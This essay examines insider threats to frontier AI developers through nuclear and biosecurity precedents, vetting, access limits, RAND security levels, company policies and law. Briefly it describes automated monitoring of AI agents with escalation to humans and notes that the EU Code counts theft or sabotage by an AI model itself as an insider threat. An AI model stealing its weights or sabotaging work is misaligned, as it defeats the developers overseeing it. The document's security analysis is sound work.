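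Frazier imagines an attack on a handful of AI experts at a party and suggests that others might then stop going to work, leave the field or move to a country that protected them better. This seems plausible, because many AI researchers could easily find other work, as could the German engineers who left Egypt in the 1960s, and few have the patriotic commitment that may keep a weapons scientist at work. Intimidation might therefore work better on them than it did in Iran. A frightened employee can become safe by resigning, whereas a company cannot avoid the loss of a data centre by giving in, because it would have to stop the same work anyway.

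There are stronger reasons to doubt that a state would try to stop AI progress by killing researchers. The attacker would have to hit several companies at once, or the companies it missed would carry on with much the same work. Destroying or disabling computing equipment would probably cause a more predictable delay. The attacker's own researchers would be just as exposed to retaliation. Israel could attack Iran's scientists without fearing a nuclear response, but neither the United States nor China could be sure of avoiding one if it attacked the other's scientists.

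AI researchers also have a better claim to civilian status than someone assembling a nuclear weapon, at least if they work on general-purpose models. Frazier thinks the law is unclear for researchers whose companies also work for the armed forces. He reads a 1989 memo by Hays Parks as ruling out attacks on key weapons scientists, although Michael Schmitt cites Parks to support the opposite view.

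Dark Reading's *Exploit Devs At Risk* made a similar comparison earlier, asking whether exploit developers, who write software that takes advantage of security flaws, would be the nuclear scientists of the next decade. Governments compete for these developers' skills, but no campaign to kill them, like the one against nuclear scientists in Iran, is publicly known. High demand for a rare skill seems to predict who will receive offers better than who will be attacked.

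### How automation changes a researcher's value

In September 2026 the AI developer Anthropic reported that its model, Claude, "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. "Leads" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a human supervises, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Claude either leads or collaborates with people in more than 90 per cent of the work. It does not work fully autonomously in any area that Anthropic measured.

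Anthropic calculated these figures from its own records, and they cover only that company. They also reflect how the work gets done, not how much each part matters. Claude could lead a quarter of the work while people still made every decision that determined whether a project succeeded.

Automation might make individual researchers less critical. If an AI system can write the code and run the experiments, a company that loses a researcher has less to replace. AI agents also leave instructions and records behind, so less knowledge exists only in someone's head. A spy might then learn more from those records than from befriending an engineer, and a saboteur might focus more on the machines.

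But as AI does more of the work, losing a researcher may delay a project by a larger proportion. Suppose a project takes 100 days and losing a particular researcher would add ten days, or 10 per cent. If AI does 26 days' worth of the work almost instantly, 74 days remain, and the same ten-day delay adds about 14 per cent. If AI does 90 days' worth, the delay doubles the length of the project. This assumes that AI cannot take over the missing person's work, which is the main uncertainty. The Decoder reports that Anthropic has already found human review of code to be its new bottleneck.

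Automation may also concentrate access in fewer people. In one of Anthropic's scenarios, a company of 100 people does the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. A state that recruited one of those 100 would have a source who knew about and could influence far more of the company's work than one employee in 10,000 does today.

Something similar is already happening on a smaller scale at Anthropic, where about 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on the most-used internal platform in August. Automated monitoring flags roughly 100,000 records of their activity each week for further automated review, and about 50 of the most serious cases go to a person. The staff who judge those cases, or who can change what the agents do, therefore have influence out of proportion to their number. Some of the people with such access may not be employees, since Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access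 comparable to that of its own staff (Ghaffary, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*). This should improve public oversight, but it will also create new insiders who need protection.

The average researcher will probably become less critical to the work, while the few who direct it or have broad access become more so. If AI could eventually do the research without people, even those few might matter less to someone trying to stop it. They may be in most danger just before then, when the company still depends on them and rivals believe it is about to reach the point at which Hendrycks and Khoja would justify sabotage. Publishing progress towards automation could reassure rivals that a company has not reached that point, or alert them that it soon will.

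### Which patterns carry over

Of the threats weapons scientists have faced, recruitment for knowledge applies most closely to AI researchers, who clearly know valuable things that they can pass on. Pressure from a researcher's own country probably applies too, and may be a greater problem in AI because so many staff work abroad. Rank is likely to be a poor guide to whom a state approaches, as it was in the nuclear cases.

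States have also targeted the suppliers of weapons programmes, and AI has suppliers too. To a state trying to delay a rival, the people who make advanced chips or run data centres may be as important as those who design the models. Discussions of protecting "AI talent" can easily leave out chip and data-centre workers.

The precedent of killing the leaders of weapons programmes applies poorly to AI researchers in peacetime, at least between nuclear powers that each have several AI developers. A smaller country with one isolated AI programme would be more like Iran, and its researchers might be in more danger than those at the best-known companies.

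It is too early to judge what a government would do if it were at war or convinced that a rival was about to build superintelligence, because no government has publicly faced that decision. Signs of growing risk would include official statements describing particular researchers as part of a weapons programme, and sanctions on named researchers, since most of the scientists Israel named in June 2025 were already under sanctions.

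## How do organisations limit the harm an insider can do?

The most dependable way to limit the harm an insider can do is to restrict what any one person can access. Employers also try to identify dangerous staff, but such people are rare, and most warning signs come from people who mean no harm.

The IAEA distinguishes between preventive measures, which keep potential insiders out or reduce their opportunities, and protective measures, which detect, delay or respond to a harmful act or limit its consequences. It recommends several layers of both, so that an insider who gets past one still faces the next. To see what each layer is for, suppose a chemist applies for a job at a laboratory that holds enriched uranium and secret designs.

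### Hiring

A laboratory hiring a chemist first has to establish who she is. It checks her identity documents, then contacts former employers, universities and referees to confirm her work history and qualifications. These checks guard against impostors, such as the North Korean workers who got remote jobs under stolen American identities, but not against a qualified chemist who applies under her own name and intends to steal.

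Investigators vet staff to judge whether they can be trusted. They may check a person's criminal record, debts, drug use and foreign ties, and interview people who know them, looking for an existing motive to cause harm or a secret that could be used for blackmail. But most known insiders turned after they had passed initial vetting and joined. Leonid Smirnov had worked at a Russian nuclear plant for many years before he stole 1.5 kg of highly enriched uranium in 1992. Later checks can fail too, as when Aldrich Ames passed lie detector tests while spying for Moscow.

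Bunn and Sagan, who cite both cases, warn managers not to assume that vetting has solved the problem. Vetting also does little to prevent coercion, since an honest employee might do almost anything to protect a child.

### Limiting access

Once the chemist starts work, the laboratory should give her only the rooms, files and systems that her current job requires. This practice, called least access or least privilege, limits the damage from a stolen password as well as from a dishonest employee. A. Q. Khan learned as much as he did partly because a translation task gave him far more access than his job required.

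But access tends to build up. The chemist may change projects twice and keep her old permissions, because nobody has a strong reason to remove them. Insiders also typically acquire more access than their role gives them, according to Martin and Mercer. A laboratory therefore has to review permissions regularly. It also needs a quick way to grant new ones, or staff will start borrowing each other's accounts.

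Compartmentation limits how much of a project each person knows. A chemist may know how to prepare a material without knowing what the finished device looks like, so anyone who recruits her gets only part of the design. This can slow research, because people cannot help with problems they don't know about. It can also hide warning signs if each department knows one odd fact about an employee and none is allowed to see the rest.

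Organisations can require two people for tasks that are too dangerous to entrust to one. Under this two-person rule, a chemist cannot open a uranium store unless a second authorised person is present who understands the work well enough to notice if the chemist does something wrong. The rule can also apply to computer systems. The US National Security Agency announced a two-person rule for its system administrators after Edward Snowden, a contractor with wide access to its systems, leaked its secrets in 2013.

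Safeguards designed to stop a single insider may fail if two people act together. Bunn and Sagan cite a database in which about 10 per cent of insider crimes involved more than one insider. Yet none of the nuclear security experts in one survey rated a group of insiders as a highly credible threat, although most rated a single insider that way.

Coercion can also defeat the two-person rule. Opening the vault at the Northern Bank in Belfast took two managers, so in 2004 thieves held both managers' families hostage and stole £26 million. A court later acquitted one of the managers of taking part willingly. An employer can make this harder by choosing the second person at random or from another site, so that nobody knows in advance whom to threaten.

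When a colleague has to approve requests, boredom is probably a bigger problem than conspiracy, because someone who has approved 200 harmless requests may not read the next one.

### During employment

The laboratory's systems log which doors the chemist opens and which files she reads or copies. Without such records, a theft of information might leave no trace. The laboratory can also monitor for unusual activity as it happens, such as a large download at night.

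Logs are useful only if somebody reads them and the insider can't manipulate them. Robert Hanssen, the FBI agent who spied for Moscow, searched the bureau's database for his name to see whether anyone was investigating him. The people who run the controls also need close review. In the database of insider crimes that Bunn and Sagan cite, guards carried out 41 per cent of insider thefts at guarded sites outside the nuclear industry.

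Many employers also ask staff to report foreign travel and close or unusual foreign contacts. Recruitment often proceeds through favours that each look harmless, and a security officer who has heard similar stories from other employees may recognise the pattern before the researcher does. Reporting depends on honesty, so it helps most with people who are uneasy or have been deceived, and hardly at all with people who volunteer to spy. It also burdens employees with families abroad more, because they have more to report. If employees lose access for months after an honest report, their colleagues will learn to leave things off the form.

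Suppose the chemist then gets into debt during a divorce. Confidential counselling, financial help and a manager who adjusts her workload may remove a motive before anyone exploits it. Someone under threat from a state will need much more help. Bunn and Sagan recommend handling complaints properly, rewarding good work and dealing with bullying managers, and think these steps are neither difficult nor expensive. They admit that nobody knows how much disgruntlement adds to the chance of nuclear theft or sabotage. Support is still worth offering, since it helps many people who would never have harmed anyone. But the chemist may avoid counselling if she could lose her job over what the counsellor writes down.

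### Investigation and departure

If an alert or a colleague's report raises a serious concern, the laboratory has to find out what happened without tipping off a guilty employee or ruining an innocent one. Investigators can preserve the records and look for an ordinary explanation, such as a new project, before they question anyone. Meanwhile, the laboratory can reduce the employee's access without treating this as a punishment.

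Mistakes at this stage can have severe consequences. Prosecutors charged Wen Ho Lee, a Los Alamos scientist, with 59 counts of mishandling nuclear secrets, and he spent nine months in solitary confinement. He eventually pleaded guilty to one count, and the judge apologised for his treatment. Bunn and Sagan note that nobody ever proved in court that he meant to help China.

When the chemist leaves, the laboratory cancels her accounts and passes, recovers its equipment and reminds her of her continuing duties. It may also check what she copied in her last weeks. Linwei Ding downloaded Google's files to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned. If the laboratory dismisses her, it should cut off her access promptly. A study of computer sabotage cited by Bunn and Sagan found that 92 per cent of the attacks followed a bad event at work, such as a dismissal, demotion or dispute. The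 British definition of an insider rightly covers former staff, because she will still remember what she knows.

### Four sets of rules

The table compares two reliability programmes, in which reviews continue throughout employment, with two broader sets of rules.

| Rules | Who is covered | What is reviewed | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Human Reliability Program | People with access to nuclear explosives or large amounts of bomb-usable material, and some others | Conduct, health, drug and alcohol use, security record | Every year, with a psychological test every third year |
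| IAEA guidance | Anyone with authorised access to a nuclear site, its systems or its sensitive information | Identity, qualifications, trustworthiness | Before employment and periodically afterwards |
| US rules for dangerous pathogens | People with access to listed microbes and toxins | Legal bars, plus suitability for the most dangerous agents | FBI approval lasts up to three years; suitability monitoring is continuous |
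| US rules for cleared contractors | Company employees with access to classified information | Criminal, financial and other records; foreign travel and contacts; conduct | Automated record checks are continuous; training is annual |

The US Energy Department's Human Reliability Program is the most detailed of its kind. Its rules, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Human Reliability Program* (2004), cover, among others, people who know the weak points in how nuclear weapons are protected during transport. Participants need the department's "Q" clearance and must pass four reviews a year.

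Under the US Department of Energy's Human Reliability Program (HRP), a supervisor considers a worker's conduct, and a doctor carries out a medical assessment that includes an interview with a psychologist. A manager then weighs both sets of findings with the results of random drug and alcohol tests, and a security specialist reviews the personnel file. The department's *What Is the HRP?* explains that a counterintelligence evaluation is no longer a general requirement, but workers in designated posts may still face one, sometimes with a lie detector.

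Between reviews, participants must report any condition that needs medication or treatment, and any sign that a colleague may be unreliable. These signs include repeated financial irresponsibility, deceit, uncontrolled anger and the appearance of unusual stress. Anyone who has been on sick leave for five working days in a row must see the programme's medical staff before returning to normal duties.

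A supervisor who reasonably believes that someone is unreliable must remove them from sensitive duties at once. The Code of Federal Regulations treats this as a precaution, and removal alone is not grounds for cutting the person's pay. The person must receive written notice within five business days. If a manager then revokes the certification, the person has 20 working days to ask for reconsideration or a hearing. At a hearing, they can call witnesses and bring a lawyer at their own expense.

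The process still favours the department. Officials must resolve any doubt against the individual, who has to show that the decision was clearly wrong or that the circumstances are extraordinary. The judge cannot consider evidence that the person has recovered or reformed since the manager's decision. This strictness is understandable around nuclear weapons, but it gives people a reason to hide an illness that programme staff would like to treat early.

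One of the best rules requires managers to consider, before adding a post to the programme, whether tighter physical or administrative controls would make that unnecessary. If so, they must introduce those controls where practicable. The department prefers to limit what a job allows someone to do rather than examine the person more closely.

In May 2026 the Department of Energy tried to make the programme expire after five years unless the department renewed it. The department's *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026) applied the same time limit to many other regulations. The department withdrew the change on 9 July after objections, but a companion proposal could still revive it, according to Foley & Lardner's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026).

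The IAEA's guidance is not binding, but it covers more people. It treats contractors, emergency crews and visiting inspectors as potential insiders if they have authorised access. Each state decides, within its privacy laws, who needs a trustworthiness assessment, and the guidance recommends stricter controls where the material is more dangerous.

American pathogen rules have two levels. Anyone who needs access to a listed microbe or toxin must pass an FBI check for legal bars, such as a serious criminal conviction or unlawful drug use. For the most dangerous agents, which include the anthrax bacterium and the Ebola virus, the institution must also assess each person's suitability before granting access, monitor it afterwards, and give staff a way to report concerns about themselves and their colleagues. Institutions have considerable freedom to decide what to ask, so two universities may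 judge the same scientist differently.

Companies that do classified work for the US government must appoint a senior official to run an insider threat programme and must monitor activity on classified networks. Their cleared employees report foreign travel, close foreign contacts and certain concerns about colleagues. Under the rules, companies should not pass on rumour or innuendo. Continuous record checks have largely replaced reinvestigations every five or ten years, so a new arrest or large debt should be discovered sooner, although a friendship with a recruiter would not appear in those records.

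### Warning signs that nobody acted on

Colleagues often notice that something is wrong. According to Bunn and Sagan, the behaviour of 97 per cent of the insiders in the study of computer sabotage had already worried a supervisor or co-worker, but their organisations had ignored it.

Bunn and Sagan's most detailed example is Nidal Hasan, an American army psychiatrist who shot and killed 13 people at Fort Hood, Texas, in 2009. For years he had defended suicide bombing in front of colleagues and superiors. Removing an officer was slow and troublesome, the army was short of psychiatrists, and some officers feared that disciplining a Muslim for his opinions would look discriminatory. His formal evaluations were all positive, and he was about to transfer, so his superiors would soon no longer have to deal with him. Two FBI-led offices knew he was writing to a suspected terrorist, and each thought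 the other was following it up.

Sharif Mobley worked at five American nuclear power plants between 2002 and 2008. Fellow union members heard him talk about holy war. The rules required them to report it, but apparently none did. Mobley is not known to have harmed any of the plants. Yemen arrested him in 2010 over alleged links with al-Qaeda.

Jack Teixeira, an Air National Guardsman, posted classified documents online in 2022 and 2023. His superiors had caught him looking at intelligence he did not need and told him to stop. The Air Force's inspector general found that some of the people who knew most about this had deliberately kept the full details from security officials, partly because they thought the officials might overreact. They were wrong about Teixeira, but their fear shows that staff can withhold concerns from a security office they expect to be harsh.

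The case of Bruce Ivins, an anthrax specialist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland, is more uncertain. The Justice Department concluded that he alone sent the anthrax letters that killed five people and sickened at least 17 others in 2001. He killed himself in July 2008 as prosecutors prepared to charge him, so no court tested the evidence, and his lawyer maintained his innocence. In 2011, a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the spores had come from.

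Bunn and Sagan accept that Ivins was probably responsible but doubt that he meant to kill anyone. They suggest that he wanted to renew interest in anthrax and in his own work on a vaccine. If so, an employer looking for disloyalty or links with terrorists would have found neither.

Closer checks would have found warning signs about Bruce Ivins, the army scientist whom the FBI blamed for the 2001 anthrax mailings. A panel led by the psychiatrist Gregory Saathoff read his medical records with a judge's permission. It reported that Ivins had a long history of mental illness, stalking and break-ins, some of it from before he joined the laboratory, and that this should have disqualified him from a clearance. He had signed forms allowing the army to see his records, but nobody followed up. In 2000 he told a therapist that he had planned to poison a young woman, and he described paranoid thoughts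 in emails to a former colleague. Entry records showed that he spent unusually long hours alone in the laboratory at night shortly before the mailings, but investigators noticed this only later.

The panel knew whom the government blamed, which probably made the warning signs look clearer than they did at the time. Many scientists suffer from depression or work late, and very few of them carry out attacks. His record of stalking and break-ins was much more unusual, and a proper background check might have found it. A rule against working alone with live anthrax might also have stopped him, even if nobody understood how ill he was.

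Investigators in the same investigation also made the opposite error, wrongly suspecting another scientist, Steven Hatfill. Officials publicly called him a "person of interest" in 2002, and the FBI followed him for months. The government later cleared him and agreed to pay him a settlement worth about $5.8 million.

### Why most alerts are false

Suppose an organisation has 5,000 staff, five of whom are harmful insiders. It buys a system that flags 90 per cent of harmful insiders and 2 per cent of everyone else.

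| | Number of people | Share flagged | People flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful insiders | 5 | 90% | 4.5 |
| Everyone else | 4,995 | 2% | About 100 |
| Total | 5,000 | | About 104 |

Only about 4 per cent of the people flagged are harmful. Harmless employees outnumber harmful ones by almost a thousand to one, so wrongly flagging even a small share of them produces far more alerts than the harmful ones do.

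The system is still useful, because someone it flags is about 43 times more likely to be harmful than an employee picked at random. That is a good reason to check the records discreetly, but not to accuse anyone, because about 24 out of 25 accusations would be wrong.

Requiring a second warning sign can help. If a second test were as accurate as the first and entirely independent of it, about four of the harmful insiders and only two other people would fail both. But warning signs are seldom independent. A divorce can leave someone short of money, distracted and working odd hours, and the system would count these as three separate warning signs.

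The sabotage study's figure of 97 per cent looks less impressive for the same reason. It covers only people known to have done harm, not the harmless colleagues who also worried somebody. If one in five employees worries somebody in a typical year, an organisation with 5,000 staff would have about 1,000 such employees, of whom at most five would be harmful.

Lie detectors have the same problem. In *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), another committee of the National Research Council imagined ten spies among 10,000 employees. A test strict enough to catch eight of them would also fail about 1,600 innocent people. If the test were lenient enough that only about 40 people failed, eight of the ten spies would pass.

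Nationality is an even worse alert. Even if 2,000 of the 5,000 employees were born abroad and, implausibly, all five insiders were among them, suspicion of the whole group would be wrong 99.75 per cent of the time. Bunn and Sagan describe how India's prime minister, Indira Gandhi, kept her Sikh bodyguards against official advice after a crackdown on Sikh separatists in 1984, and two of them killed her. Excluding a group may make sense for a handful of armed guards during a specific crisis, but a laboratory that excluded hundreds of scientists this way would lose far more than it protected.

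False alarms also make people stop paying attention. In 2012 an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters got through four fences at Y-12, an American site that stores enough uranium for thousands of bombs. They set off several alarms, but a new detection system had been producing ten times as many false alarms as the old one, and the guards had apparently tired of checking them. The intruders were outsiders, but analysts who receive 100 mistaken alerts about colleagues could easily react the same way.

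Limiting access reduces the harm insiders can do even when nobody knows who they are. Suppose five of an organisation's 5,000 staff would steal a particular design if they could. If 1,000 staff can open it, on average one of the five will be among them. If only 20 can, there is about a one in 50 chance that any of the five has access.

This assumes that harmful insiders are no more likely than others to be among the 20. In practice a hostile state would concentrate on those 20, and a determined insider would try to join them. But an employer can support and review 20 people properly, which it cannot do for a thousand.

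### What the evidence shows about the controls

Serious insider cases are so rare that it is hard to tell whether any control prevents them. Suppose one site in a hundred has such a case each year and a new control would halve that rate. A study would need about 4,700 site-years of records with the control, and as many without it, to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Few industries have enough comparable sites, and many victims keep their losses secret.

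Martin and Mercer call personnel security immature and somewhat neglected compared with cyber security. *Seven Science-Based Commandments for Understanding and Countering Insider Threats* draws on 35 years of research and stresses human factors over purely technological approaches, but acknowledges that significant gaps remain. Much of the advice to employers therefore rests on case studies, which are more useful for explaining how a control failed than for estimating how often it works.

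Physical and technical controls are easier to test, because a tester can try to get past them. In one test, a detector failed to sound three times out of five when an expert carried a radioactive sample through it, though its makers had been confident that it would work. Another study examined 120 types of seal meant to reveal tampering and found that every one could be defeated in ways the usual inspections would miss. Bunn and Sagan use these results to argue against relying on any single measure. Being easy to test may also give access controls an advantage over judgements of character, since an employer can check now whether a chemist can open a file she should not see, but has no comparable test of whether she would betray the laboratory in five years' time.

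Such tests are useful only if they aren't rigged. The contractor guarding Y-12 earned $2.2 million in bonuses and ratings of "outstanding" in mock attacks, but government inspectors reported in 2004 that its managers had been telling the guards in advance which buildings the attackers would target.

Staff also bypass controls that get in their way. At a Russian institute that Bunn visited, radiation from the building next door set off the more sensitive of two detectors every Thursday, so staff switched it off on Thursdays, and everyone who worked there knew this. Bunn and Sagan quote one security specialist's estimate that at least 30 per cent of security rules in large organisations are pointless or harmful. The specialist gives no data for the figure, but removing useless rules would probably make people more willing to follow the rest.

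### How heavy monitoring can silence people

Intensive monitoring can discourage the reports that other controls depend on. Colleagues may notice things that software cannot detect, such as a friend's sudden fear of a phone call from home. They are less likely to report this if they expect the security office to search the friend's messages and suspend him the same day, and the friend himself has even more reason to keep quiet.

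Research on ordinary workplaces gives some support to this concern. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Electronic Performance Monitoring on Work Outcomes* (Ravid and colleagues, 2022) combined 94 samples covering more than 23,000 workers. It found no evidence that monitoring improved performance, and monitoring was associated with slightly more stress and slightly lower job satisfaction. *Stripped of Agency* (Thiel and colleagues) reported an experiment in which people who believed they were being monitored were more likely to cheat, apparently because they felt less responsible for their own conduct. Neither study concerned espionage, and monitoring for theft may affect people differently from monitoring for productivity. Still, the findings suggest that employers should not assume more surveillance produces more honesty.

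Monitoring poses a more direct risk to whistleblowers. Around 2010 the US Food and Drug Administration began monitoring the computers of several of its scientists, who had complained that the agency was approving unsafe medical devices. The agency said it suspected them of leaking a company's confidential information. The *New York Times* reported in 2012 that the software had captured their messages to members of Congress, lawyers and journalists. A monitoring system cannot easily distinguish someone stealing secrets from someone collecting evidence of danger, because both may copy documents and contact outsiders.

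Employees who learn of such a case may conclude that no official channel is private. Some will stay silent, and others may go straight to a journalist. The organisation then loses its best chance to fix the problem quietly.

An employer can reduce this damage by telling staff what it monitors and why, and by focusing that monitoring on its most valuable files instead of everyone's conversations. It can also exclude messages to regulators, lawyers and official complaint bodies from routine searches, and require someone outside the security team to approve any search of a named person's communications. A spy might try to exploit these protections, but the employer has less need to read everyone's messages if the files themselves are hard to reach.

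## How far have frontier AI developers adopted these controls?

Several frontier AI developers say they restrict access to their model weights and watch for harmful insiders. None appears to have claimed publicly that it could stop an employee working for a capable foreign state, and most of what outsiders know comes from the companies themselves. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) defines the five security levels usually used to compare developers, each designed to stop a stronger attacker than the level below.

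### RAND's five security levels

RAND defined attackers by their resources. Level 3 should stop about ten experienced professionals with several months and up to $1 million. Level 4 should stop the equivalent of 100 specialists working for a year with $10 million, backed by a state that can intercept communications and give its agents legal cover. Level 5 should stop the few operations that a leading state cares about most, which have up to 1,000 people, $1 billion and several years.

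RAND first counts insiders as attackers at level 3, although it calls them one of the biggest risks to a system protected only to level 2. A company that meets level 2 may therefore still be unable to stop its own staff from stealing a model. Insiders usually have less money and skill than a criminal gang, but they start with access that the gang would have to gain.

The typical insider at level 3 is a disgruntled employee acting with little help. Someone an intelligence service has recruited or threatened can draw on its money, tools and advice, so a developer would probably need level 4 or 5 measures to stop them.

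In July 2026, RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) extended the scheme with five matching levels for algorithmic secrets. A company can aim for different levels for its weights and its methods, depending on which it thinks a rival is more likely to target. The table shows the main measures that concern staff. Each level also includes the measures from the levels below it.

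| Level | Attackers it should stop | Staff measures for weights | Staff measures added for algorithmic secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Basic security training for new staff | None |
| 2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Regular training and fake phishing emails | Exit procedures, protection for whistleblowers |
| 3 | Criminal groups, industrial spies, insiders | Background checks for everyone; extensive screening every six months for people with sensitive access | Screening of new hires in relevant roles, monitoring for unusual behaviour, spot checks |
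| 4 | Most operations by capable states | Reliability programme for people with direct access to weights; occasional integrity tests | Approval for foreign travel, disclosure of risky relationships, compulsory holidays |
| 5 | A leading state's top-priority operations | Physical protection and counterintelligence support for senior and sensitive staff | Security clearances, no remote work, tighter travel limits |

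The model for the level 4 reliability programme is the one the US Defense Department uses for people who work with nuclear weapons.

RAND does not recommend guards, counterintelligence support or other measures to make staff less likely to face threats or extortion until level 5, its highest security level. In 2024 it judged level 5 impossible to achieve, largely because some of the necessary technology did not yet exist. But companies don't need new technology to support employees under threat. RAND accepts that developers may have to start work on parts of a higher level early, and supporting these employees seems a good place to start.

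To protect model weights, RAND relies heavily on limiting what people can copy. At level 3, it suggests letting at most 20 people copy the weights, 50 work with them directly on an isolated network, and 100 run their own code on them through a connection that restricts output. In one version, each approved researcher could take out 1 gigabyte of results a month. At that rate, one person would need more than 80 years to smuggle out a 1,000-gigabyte model. RAND advises assuming that a useful copy might be a tenth of that size or smaller, which would cut the time to about eight years or less. Several people acting together could do it faster.

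No such limit works for a training method, which can leak through a conversation or a glimpse of a screen. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that the experts they consulted rated recruitment, elicitation and similar ways of targeting people as highly feasible even for the weakest attackers. Their main proposed defence is compartmentation, which becomes stricter at each level until nobody works in more than one of the most sensitive compartments. They admit that this is particularly hard in AI, where researchers often need to combine ideas from different projects.

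All of these levels rest on expert judgement. For the 2024 report, RAND interviewed 32 people, including 14 in senior posts at frontier AI companies but only two specialists in insider threats. The experts largely agreed about levels 1 and 2. On the higher levels, opinions ranged from the view that level 3 would stop any attacker to the view that no system could seriously hinder a leading state's top-priority operation. The experts also disagreed about whether a company had to cut the number of people with access to its weights to the low tens. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, from another project, begins to turn level 5 into detailed requirements for AI data centres, but it is only a first revision.

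RAND's rough assessment of the industry in 2024 also found that frontier developers had not yet comprehensively introduced eight measures it considered urgent, including insider threat programmes and cutting the number of people with access to model weights. It thought companies could introduce most of the eight within about a year.

### What the developers say

Anthropic has been the most open about what its defences do not cover. In May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4, it began applying a set of safeguards called AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. (Anthropic's numbering does not match RAND's.) Shortly before the release, it revised its policy so that ASL-3 did not have to stop "sophisticated" insiders, or insiders whom a state had compromised.

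"Sophisticated" is misleading here because Anthropic defined such insiders by access rather than skill. The term covered anyone who had, or could request, access to systems that process the weights. The exclusion therefore applies to the employees who could do the most damage and whom a state would have most reason to approach. RAND's level 3 does include them, so ASL-3 is less demanding in this respect.

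Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 but kept its exclusion of sophisticated insiders. In a risk report from the same month, quoted in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), the company said that these insiders "remain out of scope for ASL-3" and that stopping them would take "security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". The admission is useful because other companies may have the same weakness without saying so.

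Despite the exclusion, Anthropic has controls that apply to these employees. It said in 2025 that it used more than 100 security controls, including early limits on how fast data could leave its systems and a rule that two people must authorise access to the weights. Those measures would make theft harder for anyone, though Anthropic does not claim that they would stop a determined insider with the right access.

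OpenAI states its aim more broadly. Its Preparedness Framework, the policy that governs its most dangerous models, requires safeguards to withstand malicious actors "either internal or external", according to a passage quoted by Delaney and colleagues. In the safety report it published with GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI said that it controlled access to model weights, monitored for theft and had an insider-risk programme. It did not say how many people the programme covered, how they were checked or whether it expected to stop a state-backed employee.

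The *Financial Times* reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had also restricted discussion of some projects to staff admitted to them and introduced fingerprint checks for certain rooms. This resembles the compartmentation RAND recommends for algorithmic secrets. But such rules work only if no one else can hear the conversations, and in 2026 staff found a hidden recorder in one of OpenAI's conference rooms.

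The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommended security roughly equal to RAND's level 2 for models that could give serious help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. It recommended level 3 for models that could greatly speed up AI research, and level 4 for those that could automate it.

Because level 2 does not cover insiders, Google could follow its own recommendation for a model with dangerous biological knowledge even if a dishonest researcher could steal the weights. Google may well do more in practice, as the framework recommends security levels and does not describe all the company's defences. Google uncovered Linwei Ding's theft itself, but slowly. That was before it published the first version of the framework.

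Meta and xAI have said less about insiders. In February 2025 Meta said it would restrict access to a high-risk model to a core research team and access to a critical-risk model to a small number of experts, with protection against theft in both cases. It has publicly released the weights of many of its models, and guarding copies of those would be pointless. In August 2025 xAI said its security was good enough to keep "a motivated non-state actor" from stealing critical information about its models. That claim implicitly excludes states and employees working for them.

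Outsiders have little evidence with which to check these statements. Anthropic and OpenAI hold standard security certificates, for which auditors check general controls such as closing the accounts of people who leave. These audits are useful, but they do not test whether an engineer recruited by a state could take a model. None of the five companies appears to have published an independent test of that kind. The companies have a reason to keep some details secret, because thieves could use them to avoid being caught, but the secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to tell weak controls from strong ones.

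### What the law requires

The most specific rules on insiders are in the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must protect against insider threats, which under the Code include theft or sabotage by an AI model itself. The Code's measures include background checks on employees and contractors who have, or could reasonably obtain, access to unreleased model weights. Companies can use other methods that achieve the same purpose. They must also describe their security measures to the EU's AI Office, which therefore receives more information about them than the public does.

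The Code doesn't specify how thorough a background check must be. A quick look at criminal records and a six-month investigation would both count, though only the investigation would resemble vetting for classified work. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the Code, while xAI signed only the Code's safety and security chapter. Meta declined to sign, so it must show in another way that it complies with the Act.

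American state laws rely mainly on disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights from theft or tampering by "internal or external parties". They must also explain how they manage catastrophic risks from their own use of their models. According to Delaney and colleagues, New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has substantially the same text.

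Neither state sets a minimum standard. A company has to follow the plan it publishes, but it largely decides what the plan contains. This gives cautious companies a reason to promise less, because falling short of an ambitious plan carries more legal risk than meeting a modest one. The laws do make it harder for a company to advertise strong protection it does not have.

The rules on internal use matter because an insider can do harm without stealing a model's weights. Anthropic's staff had access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find and exploit unknown software flaws, for at least six weeks before the company announced it in April 2026. Developers also keep "helpful-only" versions of their models, which lack the usual safety filters, for testing. A state that recruited one employee with access to such a version could have that person ask it questions and pass on the answers. This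 would move far less data than copying the weights, and might look much like ordinary work.

### Why private companies struggle to vet their staff

An American company can get security clearances for its researchers only if they need them for government work, and with narrow exceptions only US citizens are eligible. The company can run ordinary background checks itself, but it can't search intelligence files, so it might hire someone whom a government agency already suspects of working for a foreign intelligence service.

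Foreign candidates are harder to check because many of the relevant records are in their home countries, sometimes held by the government the employer is worried about. Even asking for a certificate of good conduct could reveal to that government where the candidate is about to work. Employers cannot avoid the problem by rejecting foreign candidates, because American law restricts discrimination by nationality and citizenship, and the industry depends heavily on researchers born abroad.

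Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose a severe restriction at their highest level. Companies would limit certain algorithmic secrets to people cleared under a single country's system, such as cleared Americans, and would not routinely share them with foreign staff. At a company with many foreign researchers, this might exclude some of the people who invented the methods. It also would not stop a cleared American from selling the secrets.

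Fast growth also makes it harder for managers to notice worrying changes in employees. If a company doubles from 2,000 to 4,000 employees in a year and nobody leaves, half the staff will then have been there for less than 12 months, and their managers will have had little time to learn what is normal for each person.

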